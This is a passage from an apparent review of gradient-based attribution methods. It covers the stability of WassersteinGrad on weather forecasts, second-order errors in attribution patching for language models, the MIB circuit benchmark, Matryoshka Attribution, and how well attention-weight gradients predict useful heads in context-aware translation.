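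For forecasts one hour ahead, WassersteinGrad's maps were about 21 times as stable as SmoothGrad's on one measure of sensitivity to small input changes. But its maps were also more spread out, and blurry maps are naturally more stable than sharp ones. On a test that removes important inputs, it did only slightly better than SmoothGrad for forecasts five hours ahead, scoring 0.762 against 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. The basic version of WassersteinGrad also discards the sign of the gradient.

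The study shows that the plain gradient was noisy, but it doesn't establish whether the gradient was right. Essafouri and colleagues treat the map for the unaltered weather as the true location and the shifted maps as displaced from it, but they had no physical adjoint to confirm either. They also added independent noise at every grid point, which produces wind fields that don't occur in real weather. Some of the instability may therefore reflect how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

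### Activations inside language models

Text is discrete, but the numbers a language model computes from it, called activations, can in principle take any value. Researchers who want to know which parts of a model produce an answer often take gradients with respect to activations instead of words. If discrete words were the only cause of unreliable gradients, these gradients should be more reliable.

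Harbecke's argument also applies to activations. A finite number of texts can produce only a finite number of activations, so almost every point in the space of activations corresponds to no text. Still, gradients with respect to activations have a practical advantage, because researchers can replace an activation with any value and check the result.

The standard check is *activation patching*. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a similar one with different names, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the answer changes. The usual metric is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for a wrong one. A large change means that the patched part of the model matters. Testing every part requires a separate run for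 each.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. If M is the measure, a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement, the estimate is

∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

This formula also estimates the effect of swapping one word embedding for another. For example, if the activation changes from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1) and the gradient is (2, 1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The real effect could still be large if the gradient changes between the two activations.

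Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the error comes from. If δ = a′ − a, then

real effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. The middle term measures how far the gradient changes in the direction of the replacement. It depends mostly on the layers after the replaced part, and not on the curvature of that part itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with local curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

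Computing the middle term takes one extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang also divide its size by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score, where values near 1 or above are a warning. For the earlier function tanh(3e), moving from e = 1 to e = 0 gives a first estimate of −0.030 and a correction of −0.088, so the score is about 3. But the corrected estimate of −0.118 is still far from the real effect of −0.995, because the curvature changes along the way. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.977. On Llama-3.1-8B, this five-step method reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent.

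These errors would occur even if texts could vary continuously, because the length of the step and the curvature along it are enough to produce them. Gaps between the activations that real texts produce may allow more curvature, but Zhang and Wang did not test this.

### Estimated and real replacements

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a benchmark for methods that rank the parts of a language model. It includes tasks such as completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each ranking, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked parts and replaces the activations of all the others with values from a second text. It then measures how much of the original behaviour remains:

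f(k) = (m(kept parts) − m(no parts)) / (m(whole model) − m(no parts))

Here k is the share of the model that remains, and m is the difference in scores between two answers. When f(k) is 1, the kept parts reproduce the whole model's preference. The main score, CPR, is the average of f(k) as k goes from 0 to 1. Because the test uses real replacements, a gradient method can do well only if its ranking predicts their effects.

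Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best at this task. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods on the benchmark were a form of attribution patching and a version of it that uses Integrated Gradients. So gradients with respect to activations carry information about the effects of changing a model's parts.

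*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) later compared gradient rankings with rankings from real replacements, made one at a time. Even the weaker gradient methods broadly agreed with the paper's own, more successful method on attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer, but they disagreed with it on the blocks between the attention layers, which process each token separately. Real replacements gave rankings close to those of the new method, and so did Expected Gradients, which averages gradients at random points between the original activation and its replacement. Using derivatives was therefore not in itself the cause of the poor rankings, since derivatives taken at several points between the two activations were a better guide than the derivative at one end.

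The new method also relies on gradients. It gives every part of the model a score and moves the activations of low-scoring parts towards their values for the second text. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer. The number of parts it leaves unaltered varies randomly from step to step. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient is a version of gradient times input with an average subtracted. As training continues, the method collects gradients from many partly altered states of the model.

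It took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This margin is hard to interpret. An average f(k) of 5.6 means that the selected parts favoured the original answer several times as strongly as the whole model did, perhaps because the method left out parts that opposed it. A high score therefore helps identify what promotes an answer, but it doesn't show that the selected parts behave like the whole model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a measure of how often small selections still favour the original answer. On this measure, their standard method beat Integrated Gradients in some tests and scored slightly worse in others.

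### One example at a time

Attention weights are continuous, ranging from 0 to 1, and provide a convenient example of what averaging hides. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied translations that depend on an earlier sentence. Translating the English "it" into German, for example, requires the grammatical gender of the noun that the pronoun refers to. They forced one attention head at a time to put 99 per cent of its attention on the relevant word, and measured how often the model then preferred the right translation. They tested whether gradients with respect to the attention weights, summarised over a whole data set, could predict which heads would improve accuracy.

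How well the gradients ranked the combinations of attention head and word relation depended heavily on which loss was differentiated. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if all the useful combinations come first in the ranking. With the ordinary training loss, which considers only the probability of the correct word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven tests. With a loss that compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives, it was between 0.45 and 0.68. The models, texts and attention weights were the same, so discreteness can't explain the difference. Most of the later analysis needed real interventions on only the top 3 per cent of the ranking, which cut the computation by more than 96 per cent.

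Maka and colleagues set the attention of three heads to values from 0.01 to 0.99 and recorded the gradient at each value. Averaged over the data set, the gradient changed steadily in one direction, but for individual examples it rose and fell. It sometimes even changed sign, which means that more attention would help at one value and hurt at another.

A sign change can be correct. If the model's response to attention rises and falls, a correct derivative must change sign too, and Maka and colleagues did not compare single gradients with the real effect of small changes. Some of the irregularity may also come from their loss, which becomes flat as soon as the model prefers the right word. But a user trying to explain a single translation can't average over a data set, and the derivative at the current attention weight may give the wrong direction for any sizeable change.

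For the heated fluid, both the training data and the inputs were continuous. Some networks still had fragmented gradients, while another trained on the same data had smooth ones, so continuous inputs were not enough to make gradients orderly. The fragmentation also can't be attributed to training on discrete text, as it could be for language models.
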